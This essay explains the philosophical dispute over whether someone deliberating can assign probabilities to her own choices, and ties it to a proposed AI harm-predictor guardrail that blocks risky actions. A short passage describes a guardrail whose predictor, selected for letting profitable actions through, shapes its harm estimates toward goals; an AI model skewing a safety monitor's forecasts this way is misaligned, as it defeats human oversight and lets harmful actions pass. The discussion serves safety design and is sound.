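# Can a system forecast choices it is involved in without becoming an agent?

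## The question and the terms needed to answer it

In decision theory, the study of how to choose well under uncertainty, there is a long-running dispute about whether someone can assign probabilities to her own choices while she is still deciding. People who build forecasting systems now face a similar question, because others act on the forecasts, and those actions can change whether the forecasts come true.

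*Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (Hájek, 2016) uses the example of a diner choosing between red and white wine. Suppose her companion, who has eaten with her many times, puts the chance of red at 70 per cent. Nobody finds this odd. Then he asks for her own figure. She remembers the same dinners and knows better than he does how she feels tonight. But she will also place the order, and whatever figure she gives, she can still order either wine.

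The machine version comes from *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes a predictor, which is a system that returns probabilities in answer to queries, and a scaffold, which is the surrounding code that selects the queries and uses the answers. Before an action runs, the scaffold queries the predictor for the probability that the action will cause a specified harm. It blocks the action if the probability exceeds a threshold and otherwise lets it run. This check is called a guardrail. A high enough probability therefore prevents the action and any harm it would have caused.

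The diner and the predictor each forecast something they help to settle, because the diner chooses her own order and the predictor's answer helps determine whether the guarded action runs. Tomorrow's rain, by contrast, does not depend on what a weather forecaster thinks. But the diner knows that she is choosing and would enjoy one wine more than the other, whereas the predictor returns a number, and it is not obvious that this amounts to choosing anything.

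### Credence, options and expected utility

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. In the 1920s, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring a belief's degree by "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it". *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price, 2019) starts from the passage in which he does so. The standard way to measure a credence is with bets. *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (Rabinowicz, 2002) gives the example of someone who is equally willing to buy or sell, for 90, a bet that pays 200 if a proposition is true. Her credence in the proposition is 90/200, or 0.45.

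An option is something a person can bring about by deciding to. An act probability is a person's credence that they will take an option they are now deciding about. The diner's companion has just asked her for an act probability.

Decision theorists compare options by their expected utility, which is the sum of the values of an option's possible results, each weighted by its probability. Suppose the diner must order wine before she knows whether the kitchen is sending out fish or lamb. Her credence is 0.8 in fish and 0.2 in lamb. She values white wine at 10 with fish and 4 with lamb, and red wine at 5 with fish and 10 with lamb.

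- White: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8
- Red: 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6

So she should order white. The probabilities in this sum are about the kitchen. The sum doesn't include her own act probability for white, and a good part of the dispute is about what follows from that.

### Watching the needle and moving it

A barometer's needle drops before storms. Suppose storms come on one day in ten, but on six in ten of the days when the needle is low. Someone who sees a low needle should raise her credence in a storm from 0.1 to 0.6. This is a conditional forecast, the probability of an outcome given the news that something occurred, written P(storm | needle low). If she instead pushes the needle down with her finger, its position is no longer evidence about the air pressure, so the probability of a storm stays at 0.1. This is an interventional forecast, the probability of an outcome if something is set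 from outside, written P(storm | do(needle low)).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an intervention as a suitably exogenous causal process (one that comes from outside the system in question) with no essential connection to human action. A falling book could move the needle as well as a finger could.

The difference matters to anyone making a decision. In *Where Would We Be Without Counterfactuals?* (2012), Price describes a letter that the philosopher Nancy Cartwright received from a life insurance company. The company's policyholders lived longer than average, but buying a policy would not make someone live longer. Buying one therefore improves the conditional forecast of a person's lifespan but not the interventional forecast.

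It is less clear which kind of forecast to use for one's own choices. A waiter who hears a diner order red wine may infer something about her mood or the day she has had. While she is still considering the order, the diner could draw the same inferences from it, or she could treat it as an intervention and predict only its effects. Bengio and colleagues design their predictor to treat each answer the system releases as an intervention. It predicts what would follow from releasing the answer, without using the release itself as evidence.

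### The weak and the strong thesis

The crowding-out thesis is the claim that deliberation excludes self-prediction. Rabinowicz distinguishes two versions. According to the weak thesis, a person facing a choice "does not assign extreme probabilities, one or zero, to options" she is choosing among. According to the strong thesis, she "does not assign any probabilities at all" to them. If only the weak thesis is true, the diner may answer "70 per cent" but not "100". If the strong thesis is true, she can give no figure until she has chosen.

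Isaac Levi, one of the strong thesis's two main defenders, thought that Rabinowicz had stated the weak one badly. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, begins with what he himself calls a quibble: a diner who is certain that she will order exactly one of the two wines already gives probability one to a prediction about her choice. (Rabinowicz's wording, which concerns the options taken singly, arguably survives this.)

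His more serious point is that probability zero and impossibility are different things. If we toss a fair coin forever, an endless run of heads has probability zero, but nothing we know about the coin rules it out, so Levi would say that it remains a serious possibility. Levi's version of the weak thesis requires every option to remain a serious possibility for the person deliberating, though an option could in principle have probability zero and still be one. She must not be fully certain that she will take a given option, or that she will not. Rabinowicz's weak thesis entails Levi's, but not the other way round. From here on, "the weak form" means the ban on certainty, and "the strong form" means the ban on any act probability.

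Most defenders of either form apply it only to the person deliberating and only to the choice she is making now. They accept that her companion can forecast what she will order at dinner. They also accept that she can forecast it herself that afternoon, before she starts thinking about it, and that during dinner she can forecast what she will order next week.

Writers also differ on how strictly to take "cannot". Hájek reads the thesis as a claim that a person who deliberates and holds act probabilities at the same time is making a mistake of rationality. Rabinowicz mentions a milder reading, which he finds more plausible, on which the diner does have a probability for red as a knower but has to set it aside when choosing. She can switch between the two attitudes as often as she likes, but she cannot take both at once.

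### From Kant to Levi

Philosophers often trace the thesis to Kant, who held in *Groundwork for the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785) that a rational being can consider himself from two standpoints. From one, he belongs to the world of the senses, and the laws of nature govern what he does. From the other, he belongs to a world whose laws rest on reason alone, and he has to think of his will as free. Rabinowicz cautions that Kant "does not quite say" that actions are predictable only from the first standpoint. Kant's two standpoints also apply to everyone's actions, including other people's, whereas in the modern dispute Spohn and Levi contrast a person deliberating now with everyone who is merely watching.

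Ramsey came much closer to the modern thesis in *General Propositions and Causality*, a manuscript he wrote in 1929. He wanted to know why we think of the future as depending on the present, and of the past as settled. His answer starts from someone deliberating. To an onlooker, what I do now can be a sign of what happened earlier, but to me, as I decide, it makes a difference only to the probability of what comes later. "In a sense", he wrote, "my present action is an ultimate and the only ultimate contingency."

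Price reads this as generalising a familiar point, that it is odd for a voter to say "I know I'll vote for Obama, but I'm still making up my mind." On this reading, Ramsey extended the point from knowledge to credence of any degree, holding that while I deliberate, I cannot regard anything I know as evidence about what I will do. He did allow that a person can wonder about her own future conduct and ask "Shall I be able to keep it up?", but only by treating her future self as a separate person.

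The dispute became a technical one through Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965). Earlier theories had kept acts apart from the states of the world that have probabilities. Jeffrey put acts, states and consequences into a single pool of propositions, and everything in the pool received a probability, acts included. His expected utilities use the conditional probability of a consequence given an act, which the textbooks define as a ratio:

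P(consequence | act) = P(consequence and act) / P(act)

Without a probability for the act, the ratio is undefined. Taking conditional probabilities as basic avoids this problem, and Ramsey had already thought it possible to have a degree of belief in *q* given *p* without a definite degree of belief in *p*. But Jeffrey's theory, as he built it, requires act probabilities. Rabinowicz lists Jeffrey among the defenders of the weak thesis, so Jeffrey seems to have accepted one form of the claim while his own theory contradicted the other.

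Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, rejected Jeffrey's theory because he held that an adequate model of decision "must not explicitly or implicitly contain any subjective probabilities for acts". He defined an act as something that is, within the model, under the decider's complete control. A walk across town therefore counts as an act if the model leaves out everything that might stop the walker.

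The word "implicitly" extends the ban a long way. Suppose the diner believes that the waiter will bring a decanter with probability 0.9 if she orders red and 0.1 if she orders white, and suppose her overall credence in a decanter is 0.58. Then she has an act probability whether she wants one or not:

P(red) = (0.58 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.6

Anyone who holds that she cannot assign the 0.6 must hold the same about the 0.58. On Spohn's principle, a person who is deliberating has no unconditional probability for any event that depends on her decision. The same arithmetic applies to the guardrail. The overall probability that harm will occur depends on a forecast of the guardrail's own verdict, but the probability of harm if the action is set to run does not.

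Levi supplied the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction" and credited Spohn and the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld with pushing him to the strong form. The slogan is slightly misleading, because the strong form also forbids credences about one's own choices that don't amount to predictions. Hájek gives the example of someone who assigns each of a million lottery tickets a one-in-a-million chance of winning, and so has a million credences but has predicted no winner. Hájek prefers the name DARC, for "Deliberation Annihilates Reflexive Credences". Spohn and Levi argued for the thesis partly from what happens when people bet on their own choices. Rabinowicz, Hájek and the decision theorist James Joyce are among those who reject it.

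### Two meanings of "agent"

Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, complain that both camps pay too little attention to what they mean by "credence", "deliberation" and "agent". An example from their paper on Ramsey shows how much can depend on the meaning of "agent". A man carries a digital assistant that continually updates probabilities for what he may do next, based on data such as his purchases and restaurant bookings. If the man and the device together count as one agent, that agent has act probabilities even while the man deliberates, but the dispute remains if the man alone is the agent.

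In the philosophical dispute, an agent is someone who deliberates over options that she controls. Influence alone is not enough. Someone whose careless remark about the wine list sways the next table has affected their order without choosing it. A system can likewise forecast a choice that it influences without being an agent in this sense, as long as it does not treat the choice as its own to make. The harder case is someone who is already deliberating and also wants to forecast her choice. Those who accept the strong form of the crowding-out thesis think she has to stop deliberating in order to forecast, while those who reject it think she can do both. In her case, the answer to the title question depends on whether the thesis is true.

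AI safety researchers usually use "agent" in a different sense. For Bengio and colleagues, an agent selects its outputs in order to achieve goals, whether or not it deliberates. A predictor would therefore become an agent if it shaped its probabilities to bring something about. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a related causal test, in which an agent is a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently.

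Two guardrails could return the same low estimate of harm for the same action, one because the evidence suggests that the action is harmless, and the other because its developers kept whichever predictors let the most profitable actions through. The second is an agent in the sense used in work on AI, even if nothing inside it resembles a diner choosing between red and white wine. This holds whether or not the crowding-out thesis is true. Bengio and colleagues hope to prevent such cases through consequence-invariant training, in which no signal rewards or selects a predictor for the effects of releasing its predictions.

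Their claim covers only the predictor. The scaffold may use forecasts of consequences to decide what to release, under rules that people can inspect. Bengio and colleagues also state that someone could build an agent that includes their predictor. As with the man and his digital assistant, the answer can depend on where one draws the boundary of the system.

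## Betting on one's own choice

If a person's credences show in the bets she will accept, the diner's companion could try to get the figure he asked for by offering her bets on which wine she will order. Spohn and Levi both considered such offers and concluded that her responses would not reveal an act probability. They took this as a reason to deny that she has one.

### How a price measures a credence

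A bet has a price, which the buyer pays whatever happens, and a stake, which she collects if she wins. Her net gain from winning is the stake minus the price. If her credence that she will win is *p*, the expected value of buying the bet is

p × (stake − price) − (1 − p) × price = p × stake − price

This is zero when *p* equals the price divided by the stake. By her own estimate, selling the bet then also has an expected value of zero, so she is equally willing to buy or sell it. Rabinowicz calls such a bet fair and calls the ratio of price to stake her betting rate.

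The diner's credence that the kitchen is sending out fish is 0.8. A fair bet on fish that pays 10 therefore costs 8, and one that pays 5 costs 4. The ratio of price to payout has to be the same for all amounts, because otherwise no single number could count as her credence. With real money the ratio stays constant only for small sums, so the bets below pay out in the units she uses to value the wines.

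### Spohn's argument

Suppose white wine is worth 10 to her tonight and red is worth 6. Without any bets, she would order white. Her companion offers her a bet on red that costs 10 and pays 15. If she buys it and orders red, she gets 6 from the wine and a net 5 from the bet, for a total of 11. That is more than the 10 she would get from white, so she takes the bet.

Suppose he had instead offered her a bet on red that costs 4 and pays 6. The price is still two-thirds of the stake, but the net gain of 2 raises red only to 8, so she turns the bet down and orders white. If her willingness to bet depended on her credence in red, she would have treated the two offers alike. As Spohn put it, her readiness to bet on an act depends "only on his gain", and on whether that gain is large enough to make the act her top preference.

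She would also pay 95 for a bet on red that pays 100, because the net gain is again 5. She would sell that bet for 95 too, since she could keep the money and order white. By the definition above, the bet is fair and her betting rate for red is 0.95. But she would also take either side of a bet that costs 10 and pays 100, so her rate is also 0.1. Rabinowicz and Eriksson (2014), in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*, call this a case of "too many fair bets".

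Liu and Price explain why this happens. A bet on fish has an uncertain payoff, but a bet on red attaches a fixed reward to something she can choose to do. They compare a person's options to a bank of toggle switches that she can set freely. If the gambles are well chosen, the pattern of her settings reveals her beliefs about the world. An extra gamble on the position of one switch only gives her a reason to set it one way. Her companion learns from her response how much she prefers white to red, but not how likely she thinks she is to order either.

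Rabinowicz found a gap in Spohn's argument, which assumes that she is certain to order red if she buys the bet. If she buys the bet for 10 and then orders white, she gets wine worth 10 but loses the 10 she bet, so she ends up with nothing. If *q* is her credence that she would order red after buying the bet, then buying it is worth 11*q*. That is more than the 10 she can have without the bet only when *q* is above about 0.91.

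She may be sure that the order is under her control, because the waiter will bring whatever she decides on, and still be unsure what she will decide once she has bought the bet. To be certain of following through, she has to be certain that she will choose rationally. If she can also work out which wine it is rational to order, she will be certain which wine she will order, and even the weak form of the crowding-out thesis rules that out. Spohn would not want to defend the strong form by denying the weak one.

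Rabinowicz repairs the argument himself. If the bet costs 10 and pays 110, it is worth buying when *q* is above about 0.09, so she no longer needs to be nearly certain. Before the offer, she thought it unlikely that she would order red. After hearing it, she expects to buy the bet and then order red to collect, so the offer has changed her act probability. But a betting rate is a disposition to accept bets if someone offers them, and it cannot depend on whether anyone has offered one. Her act probability before the offer was therefore not a betting rate.

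### Levi's argument

Levi starts with a woman choosing between two wines, who prefers the white. Her companion offers her a bet that pays 5 if she orders it, at a price they have not yet settled. She now has four options, because she can order either wine and either buy or decline the bet.

| | Orders white | Orders red |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the bet | 10 + 5 − price | 6 − price |
| Declines the bet | 10 | 6 |

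At any price below 5, she does best to buy the bet and order white. At exactly 5 she breaks even on the bet, so she is still willing to buy it. Above 5 she declines. The most she will pay for a bet that pays 5 is therefore 5, so her betting rate for white is 1.

If credences are betting rates, she has credence 1 that she will order white. Levi adds that she would pay the whole stake, without even an infinitesimal discount. He infers that she is fully certain of ordering white, so red is no longer a serious possibility for her. On his version of the weak form, a wine that is not a serious possibility is not one of her options, so white is her only option.

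The same reasoning applies whenever she prefers some options to others. Her only options would always be the ones that the principles of rational choice permit, so a principle such as "maximise expected utility" would never rule anything out. Levi calls this result "death to any non trivial account of rational choice". To avoid it, he denies that a person has act probabilities while deliberating.

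Levi does not claim that act probabilities are incoherent, and he objects to Rabinowicz's saying that he does. Someone could consistently accept that she never has more than one option. Levi's conclusion follows only for those who equate credences with betting rates and also want principles of choice to rule out, at least sometimes, something a person could have done.

Levi's method of finding the diner's betting rate can give rates that are not coherent credences. With a stake of 100, she would pay up to 100 for a bet on white. If her companion offered a bet on red instead, she would pay up to 96, because a net gain of 4 would make red as attractive to her as white. Her betting rates are then 1 and 0.96 for two outcomes that cannot both occur, but coherent credences in such outcomes add up to at most 1.

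Rabinowicz makes a similar point about ties. If the two wines are equally good and the diner may bet on either but not both, she would pay the full stake for either bet. Levi replies that nobody would pay full price for both bets, and that when she has no preference, the price of each single bet is undetermined. But Rabinowicz's diner never has to buy both, and her highest price in the table is the full stake whichever wine she bets on. If Rabinowicz is right, anyone who equates credences with betting rates reaches the strong form directly, without having to ask which options are serious possibilities. These prices also make it hard to believe that they are credences at all.

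### A bet considered on its own

Rabinowicz's main objection is to Levi's inference from the table to the price. The table shows that the diner is willing to buy the bet and order white, but it doesn't follow that she is willing to buy the bet. If she pays 5 for a bet that pays 5, she cannot gain anything, and she loses 5 if she orders red. She should therefore not buy the bet if she has any doubt about what she will order.

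He compares her to a motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle. The motorist is willing to swerve into the other lane and accelerate, and also willing just to swerve. But if he doubts that he will swerve, he is not willing to accelerate, because accelerating is a good idea only if he also swerves. Likewise, the bet on white is worth its price only if she also chooses white. In Rabinowicz's view, her credence is related to the price she would pay for the bet "on its own", and the table doesn't show that price.

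Levi answered in 2007 that the example rules out such doubts, because buying the bet and ordering white is a single option, which she can carry out by choosing it. If she isn't sure that she would order white after buying the bet, the combination isn't an option for her and the example has changed. He also thinks that to consider the bet on its own, she would have to be able to accept or refuse it while having no control over the wine. Her price would then reflect her credence and not her taste for white. But she would not be deliberating about the wine, so there would be no deliberation to crowd out prediction.

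This is a good defense of the table. If she settles the bet and the wine in one decision, the motorist's worry doesn't arise. But on Levi's account, the price she is then willing to pay depends on what she controls, not on what she expects. He says that her betting rate while she is choosing between the wines, if she has one, does not reveal how probable she thinks it is that she will order white.

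Rabinowicz anticipated much of this. He concedes that two choices made by the same person at the same moment may be one choice. He also concedes that if all credences are betting rates, a person who is deliberating has no credences about her options, but he takes this as a reason to deny that all credences are betting rates. The two of them now agree about most of what happens when the diner bets on her own order, but they disagree about whether a credence has to show up as a betting rate.

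### Does the worse wine drop out?

Hájek attacks the step after the betting, where Levi concludes that red is no longer an option. He points out that a rational person need not be certain that she will choose rationally. Her evidence about her own rationality is inductive and may mislead her. Even if she is rational now, she may lapse before the waiter arrives, or fail to choose at all. Levi derives her certainty from the price she would pay for the bet, not from confidence in her own rationality, so this reply works best together with Rabinowicz's, because a diner with such doubts should refuse to pay the full stake.

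A more damaging reply is that even if she is certain to choose rationally, she may not know which wine is the rational choice, and may be deliberating to find out. Until she has ruled red out, it remains a serious possibility. Levi's example begins with someone who already strictly prefers white, so she has already done most of her deliberating. Levi could say that an ideally rational diner would see at once which wine was better. Hájek answers that such a diner wouldn't deliberate, and that the slogan should then be that rationality crowds out deliberation.

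Ties raise a different difficulty. Suppose she likes the wines equally and decides to choose by tossing a fair coin. The principles of choice permit both wines, so they exclude nothing, yet she has a real choice to make. Hájek thinks she should also have credence one-half in choosing each wine. Levi can accept that the principles exclude nothing in some cases, since he only needs them to exclude something in others. But then his argument about vacuous principles gives him no reason to deny that she has probabilities for her acts in tied cases, which the strong form also covers.

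Hájek and Rabinowicz also question Levi's sense of "option". A diner who is certain she won't order red is still able to order it. Rabinowicz suggests a less controversial restriction, on which red is not an option if she believes she wouldn't order it even after giving it some thought. Red is still an option in this sense if she expects to order white merely because she doesn't plan to consider red.

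### Bets that change what they measure

Credences can also differ from betting rates in cases that don't involve deliberation. Hájek is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight. If someone gave him a bet that paid a million dollars for falling asleep, his confidence would drop sharply, because he would lie awake trying to win it. This doesn't mean he had no credence about falling asleep before he heard of the bet.

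In 1926, Frank Ramsey built a theory of credence on betting, which he called the "old-established" way of measuring belief. He noticed that offering someone a bet can change the belief it is meant to measure, and compared this to measuring an electric force by introducing a charge, which disturbs the distribution being measured. Rabinowicz and Eriksson develop the idea, arguing that a person's willingness to bet on something depends on how likely she thinks it would be if she bet on it, given that she had the opportunity. Her betting rate matches her present credence only when neither the opportunity nor the bet changes how likely she thinks it is.

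Rabinowicz and Eriksson doubt that the problem is limited to bets on one's own conduct. An offer to bet can, in principle, carry information about anything, even the weather. If the waiter, who has just come from the kitchen, offered the diner a bet that fish was on its way, she would wonder what he knew.

Rabinowicz and Eriksson also consider Sebastian Enqvist's proposal that a person's credences are given by the bets her double in another possible world would make about this world. The double's bet on red could not tempt the real diner to order red, but the double might still learn something from being offered the bet. Their deeper complaint is that we would be designing such a bet to match a credence we already understood in some other way, so the bet would no longer explain what a credence is.

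### Not knowing which side one will hold

Rabinowicz nevertheless tried to design a bet that wouldn't affect the diner's choice. In what he calls a betting commitment, she and her companion fix a price and a stake for a bet on white, and she agrees to buy or sell the bet, whichever her companion requires, without knowing which it will be. Buying would give her a reason to order white, and selling would give her a reason to order red. Rabinowicz thinks that as long as she has no idea which she will have to do, she has no new reason to order either.

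Rabinowicz takes "no idea" to mean that she has no definite probability for either side, rather than an even chance of each. If she knew that a coin would decide who bought and who sold, the expected payoffs from buying and selling would cancel out at every price, and we could learn nothing from her acceptance. He combines this assumption with a rule from Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin, under which she works out each act's expected utility for every probability she can't rule out, and chooses the act whose lowest expected utility is highest.

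Suppose her credence in white is 0.7 and the stake is 10. At a price of 6, buying is worth 0.7 × 10 − 6 = 1 to her and selling is worth −1. The lower value is −1, so she refuses. At a price of 8, buying is worth −1 and selling is worth 1, so she refuses again. At 7, both are worth zero, and she is willing to commit. The price she accepts, divided by the stake, equals her act probability.

Rabinowicz admits that such complete uncertainty is very rare and that the device would be of little use for finding out anyone's credences. The slightest hint about which side she will hold gives her a reason to order one of the wines. The result also depends on the rule for choosing under uncertainty. Under Levi's own rule, Rabinowicz notes, she should refuse even at 7, because she can lose only by accepting.

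If she also applies the Gärdenfors and Sahlin rule to the wine, it gives her a new reason to order white, which the commitment was supposed to avoid. Having committed herself at 7, she can lose at most 3 if she orders white and at most 7 if she orders red. Rabinowicz and Eriksson observe in their later paper that when a bookmaker tells you which side of the bet you hold only after you have accepted, you may well suspect that he knows something you don't, and refuse the price that matches your credence. The commitment shows at most that an act probability could have some connection with betting under very unusual conditions.

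### How a missing probability spreads

The strong form has consequences well beyond the wine. As the example of the decanter showed, an overall credence in something that depends on the diner's order can fix an act probability. To put this generally, let A be her ordering red, and let E be any event that is more likely, or less likely, if she does. The probability of E is the average of its probabilities in the two cases, weighted by how likely each case is:

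P(E) = P(E | A) × P(A) + P(E | not A) × (1 − P(A))

Solving for P(A) gives

P(A) = [P(E) − P(E | not A)] / [P(E | A) − P(E | not A)]

Suppose her companion nearly always orders cheese to go with red wine and seldom with white. She puts the probability of cheese at 0.9 if she orders red and 0.2 if she orders white. If she also has an overall credence of 0.55 that he will order cheese, then

P(A) = (0.55 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.35 / 0.7 = 0.5

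The strong form therefore requires her to give up the 0.55, even though it concerns somebody else's order. She can still say that the probability of cheese is between 0.2 and 0.9 and calculate her expected utilities, which require only the two conditional probabilities.

Even conditional probabilities alone can sometimes fix the probability of an act. Suppose she also thinks the probability that she orders red is 9/11 given that he orders cheese, and 1/9 given that he doesn't. Together with the 0.9 and the 0.2, these figures again fix P(A) at 0.5. Rabinowicz points out that someone who knows in enough detail how her acts and other events are evidence for each other may end up with an act probability she never assigned.

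Hájek illustrates the point with a choice between holidays in Italy and Iraq. If he believes that his wife will be worried if and only if he goes to Iraq, then while he is deciding he may not have any credence that she will be worried. If he has a twin who always chooses as he does, he may not have any credence about the twin's choice either. Hájek acknowledges that a defender of the strong form can accept all this, and both Levi and Spohn accept the general principle.

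Levi thinks such consequences are a large part of why the thesis matters. In a well-known result in game theory, Robert Aumann assumes that all the players start with the same probabilities for every combination of their acts. Each player can then work out the probability of one of her own acts by adding up the probabilities of the combinations that include it. If Levi is right, game theorists have to give up that assumption. Rabinowicz thinks most of game theory could survive the strong form of the thesis, but says he does not know whether results like Aumann's could.

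### Tonight's wine and next Tuesday's

Spohn's repaired argument may prove more than its defenders want. Suppose the diner thinks it unlikely that she will order red next Tuesday, and her companion offers her a large bet that she will. She expects she would buy the bet and then order red on Tuesday to collect, so the offer raises her credence that she will order red then, just as the earlier offer did for tonight. If this showed that she has no act probability for tonight's order, it would also show that she has no credence about Tuesday's.

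Levi holds that someone choosing tonight's wine can have a probability for what she will choose on Tuesday. Tuesday's wine is not yet hers to choose, and she can predict that choice as she would predict someone else's. Spohn took longer to reach this view. In 1977 he discussed a man who says he is very unlikely to wear shorts outdoors next winter. Spohn took the man to be forecasting his circumstances, meaning that the weather, fashion or a large cash offer was unlikely to make shorts the best choice. In 1978 Spohn seems to have considered extending the strong form to future acts, but by 1999 he allowed people probabilities for their future acts and denied them only for present ones. The philosopher Frederic Schick, who defends the weak form, extends it to future options, arguing that people can agonise over a choice in advance.

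Rabinowicz gives an example that counts against Schick. In a game of at most three moves, player X can stop at once, which gives both players 9, or pass the move to Y. Y can stop, which gives both players nothing, or pass the move back. X then chooses whether both get nothing or both get 10. X should pass at the start only if she expects to choose the 10 at the end. If she can't predict her own later choice, she might well take the safe 9.

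A defender of the repaired argument can keep it from applying to Tuesday's choice by supposing that the diner will forget the bet as soon as she has made it, and that her companion will pay up only after she has chosen. A bet she has forgotten cannot affect what she chooses on Tuesday, so her price for it can reflect her credence. The same assumption would also preserve the probability of tonight's act, unless she decides on the bet and the wine at the same moment and has no time to forget. The distinction between present and future choices then depends on whether the two decisions are simultaneous, and if they are, it is natural to treat them as a single choice among Levi's four options. Rabinowicz and Eriksson later remarked that the more outlandish the assumptions required, the less plausible it is that betting explains what credences are.

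The strong form can rule out credences about later choices as well as today's. If the diner believes that she will order the same wine on Tuesday as tonight, Tuesday's wine depends on tonight's by the formula above, so the strong form rules out a credence about either.

The strong form of the thesis also makes the diner's credences change at odd times. Suppose that at four in the afternoon she has credence 0.7 that she will order red. At seven she starts to think about it, and from then until she decides she has no credence about her order. Hájek objects that she neither gains nor loses evidence at seven, and on the usual view people should revise their credences only in response to evidence. He also appeals to Levi's own view that a change in point of view must be justified by the goals of the inquiry. It is hard to see what goal the diner would serve by discarding the 0.7. The milder reading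 of the thesis avoids this problem because she keeps the credence and only sets it aside while she chooses.

### Credences without betting rates

The betting arguments establish that while the diner is deciding, no price for a bet on what she will order measures how likely she thinks she is to order it. Anyone who defines credences as betting rates has to accept the strong form. Liu and Price reach a similar result for Ramsey's theory, in which a credence is a disposition to choose some gambles over others. They conclude that the theory does not cover credences about a choice one is now making, but add that it is easy to extend the theory to cover them.

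This argument establishes the strong form in general only if a credence is nothing more than a disposition to bet, and the sleeper's million dollars is a good reason to think it is more. Rabinowicz and Eriksson suggest that credences have two functions, tracking the truth and guiding behaviour, and that the betting definition leaves out the first. The diner remembers what she has ordered at a hundred other dinners, and that evidence could support a credence of 0.7 in red even if no bet could reveal that credence. However, Price argues separately, from evidence and authority, that she cannot use this evidence while she is deciding.

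Levi and Spohn also hold that a person's probabilities for her own acts are of no use to her in choosing, which could be true even if credences had nothing to do with bets. As early as 1977, Spohn put the betting argument second, after the argument that act probabilities play no role in decision making. Levi allows that someone could assign probabilities to her options while deliberating, but he calls them a "useless epiphenomenon" in her deliberation. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) calls his attitude to the principle "a bit more sophisticated" than it was. He accepts that a person may believe that she will do what she intends. But this belief comes from her intention and plays no part in forming it, so he still keeps the belief out of the model of her decision.

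## Resolving to quit smoking when the record predicts failure

Suppose a smoker is deciding one Sunday whether to quit. She has faced the same decision on forty earlier Sundays. She put it off on thirty-six of them and quit on the other four, but each time she started again within a few months. Her doctor tells her that about one in five patients like her who quit are still off cigarettes a year later.

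The probability that she will decide tonight to quit is 0.1, based on past Sundays. This is an act probability, which the strong form of the crowding-out thesis rules out. If she does decide to quit, the probability that she will last a year is 0.2, based on the doctor's patients. Whether she lasts depends on what she chooses later, when a friend offers her a cigarette or she has had a bad day at work. Spohn and Levi would let her forecast those choices as she would forecast anyone else's. Other philosophers think that relying on the doctor's figure would also be a mistake.

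### Evidence and authority

Price denies that the forty Sundays are evidence for the smoker while she is deciding. The computer scientist Judea Pearl had said that there is evidence about how people will choose, but that they should ignore it when choosing. Price replied, in a passage Hájek quotes, that "there isn't evidence in the first place, from the actor's own perspective."

Hájek thinks the smoker plainly has evidence about what she will choose. She remembers those Sundays better than anyone, and she may also notice a slight inclination to put the question off again, a "tickle" that nobody else can detect. He adds that people can have credences without evidence. For example, someone in the middle of a maze who knows nothing about either path might reasonably start with a credence of one-half in taking each.

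Price also appeals to the smoker's authority over her own choice. Whatever the doctor predicts about tonight, she can settle the matter by deciding, and Price thinks this authority "trumps" any merely predictive claim. Hájek replies that if so, the doctor is the one who should have no credence. That isn't quite right, since her authority doesn't override the prediction until she has decided. Still, the power to overrule a forecast doesn't make the forecast less likely to be right. She had the same authority on all forty Sundays, and on thirty-six of them she used it to put the question off.

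Fernandes (2016), in *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, argues that Price has merged two views. The first is that the smoker is free to decide regardless of what her evidence suggests. The second is that she seems free to herself partly because her evidence leaves open what she will decide. If her freedom doesn't depend on her evidence, she can believe on good grounds that she will put off the question of quitting and still sensibly deliberate about it. Her authority over the decision then gives her no reason to drop that belief.

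A narrower claim is easier to defend. Even if the smoker has a credence of 0.1 that she will decide to quit tonight, this doesn't help her decide. White (2020), in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, discusses a similar case, in which someone wondering whether to get up thinks he will probably stay in bed. If he treats this as a reason to get up, and it persuades him, he is no longer likely to stay in bed, so he loses that reason. He can't sensibly treat it as a reason to stay in bed either, because whether the prediction comes true is up to him.

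### Treating oneself as an object

The philosopher Jennie Louise discusses, but does not endorse, an argument that self-prediction involves a contradiction. The smoker assumes that she can act on her reasons when she deliberates, but when she predicts what she will do, she seems to assume that she is merely "an object in the world", moved by causes outside her control. Louise responds to the argument by treating agency as a matter of degree.

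Hájek rejects the claim that forecasting a person means treating her as an object. If it did, the doctor would be treating the smoker as an object, and so would the smoker herself whenever she forecast her own choices for next week. People often forecast what someone will do by imagining themselves in her position. A friend who is sure the smoker will collect her son from school is relying on her to have reasons and act on them.

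Some philosophers say instead that she cannot take both standpoints at once, just as nobody can see the duck-rabbit drawing as a duck and as a rabbit at the same moment. Hájek answers that a credence isn't an experience, since people have credences they are not attending to, and a committee can deliberate and have credences without experiencing anything. In 2015 Price suggested that someone deliberating may have "muted" credences about her choice, which don't guide it. Hájek welcomes this as a retreat, since a muted credence is still a credence.

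### Hájek's case for act probabilities

If the strong form is true, the smoker's credence vanishes when she starts to deliberate, as the diner's did. Hájek argues that this conflicts with two principles that many philosophers of probability accept. One is conditionalization, the standard rule for revising credences. If someone learns E and nothing else, her new credence in any proposition X should equal her old conditional probability P(X | E). The smoker doesn't follow this rule when her credence of 0.1 disappears, because she has learned nothing.

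Under Bas van Fraassen's Reflection principle, a person's credence now should be the average of the credences she might have later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If she thinks at lunch that her credence that evening is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.15, her credence at lunch should be 0.1. But if she knows that she will be deliberating that evening, and the strong form is true, she has no later credence to average.

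Hájek also observes that people compare the probabilities of their options while deliberating. Someone torn between two job offers hears that one university has raised its salary by $10,000, and naturally thinks she is more likely to accept that offer. A defender of the strong form could say that she has noticed only that the offer is more attractive. It is harder to say what a deliberator should do with an expert's forecast. If the smoker's trusted doctor puts the chance that she will decide to quit tonight at 0.1, she would ordinarily adopt that figure, as she would a meteorologist's for rain.

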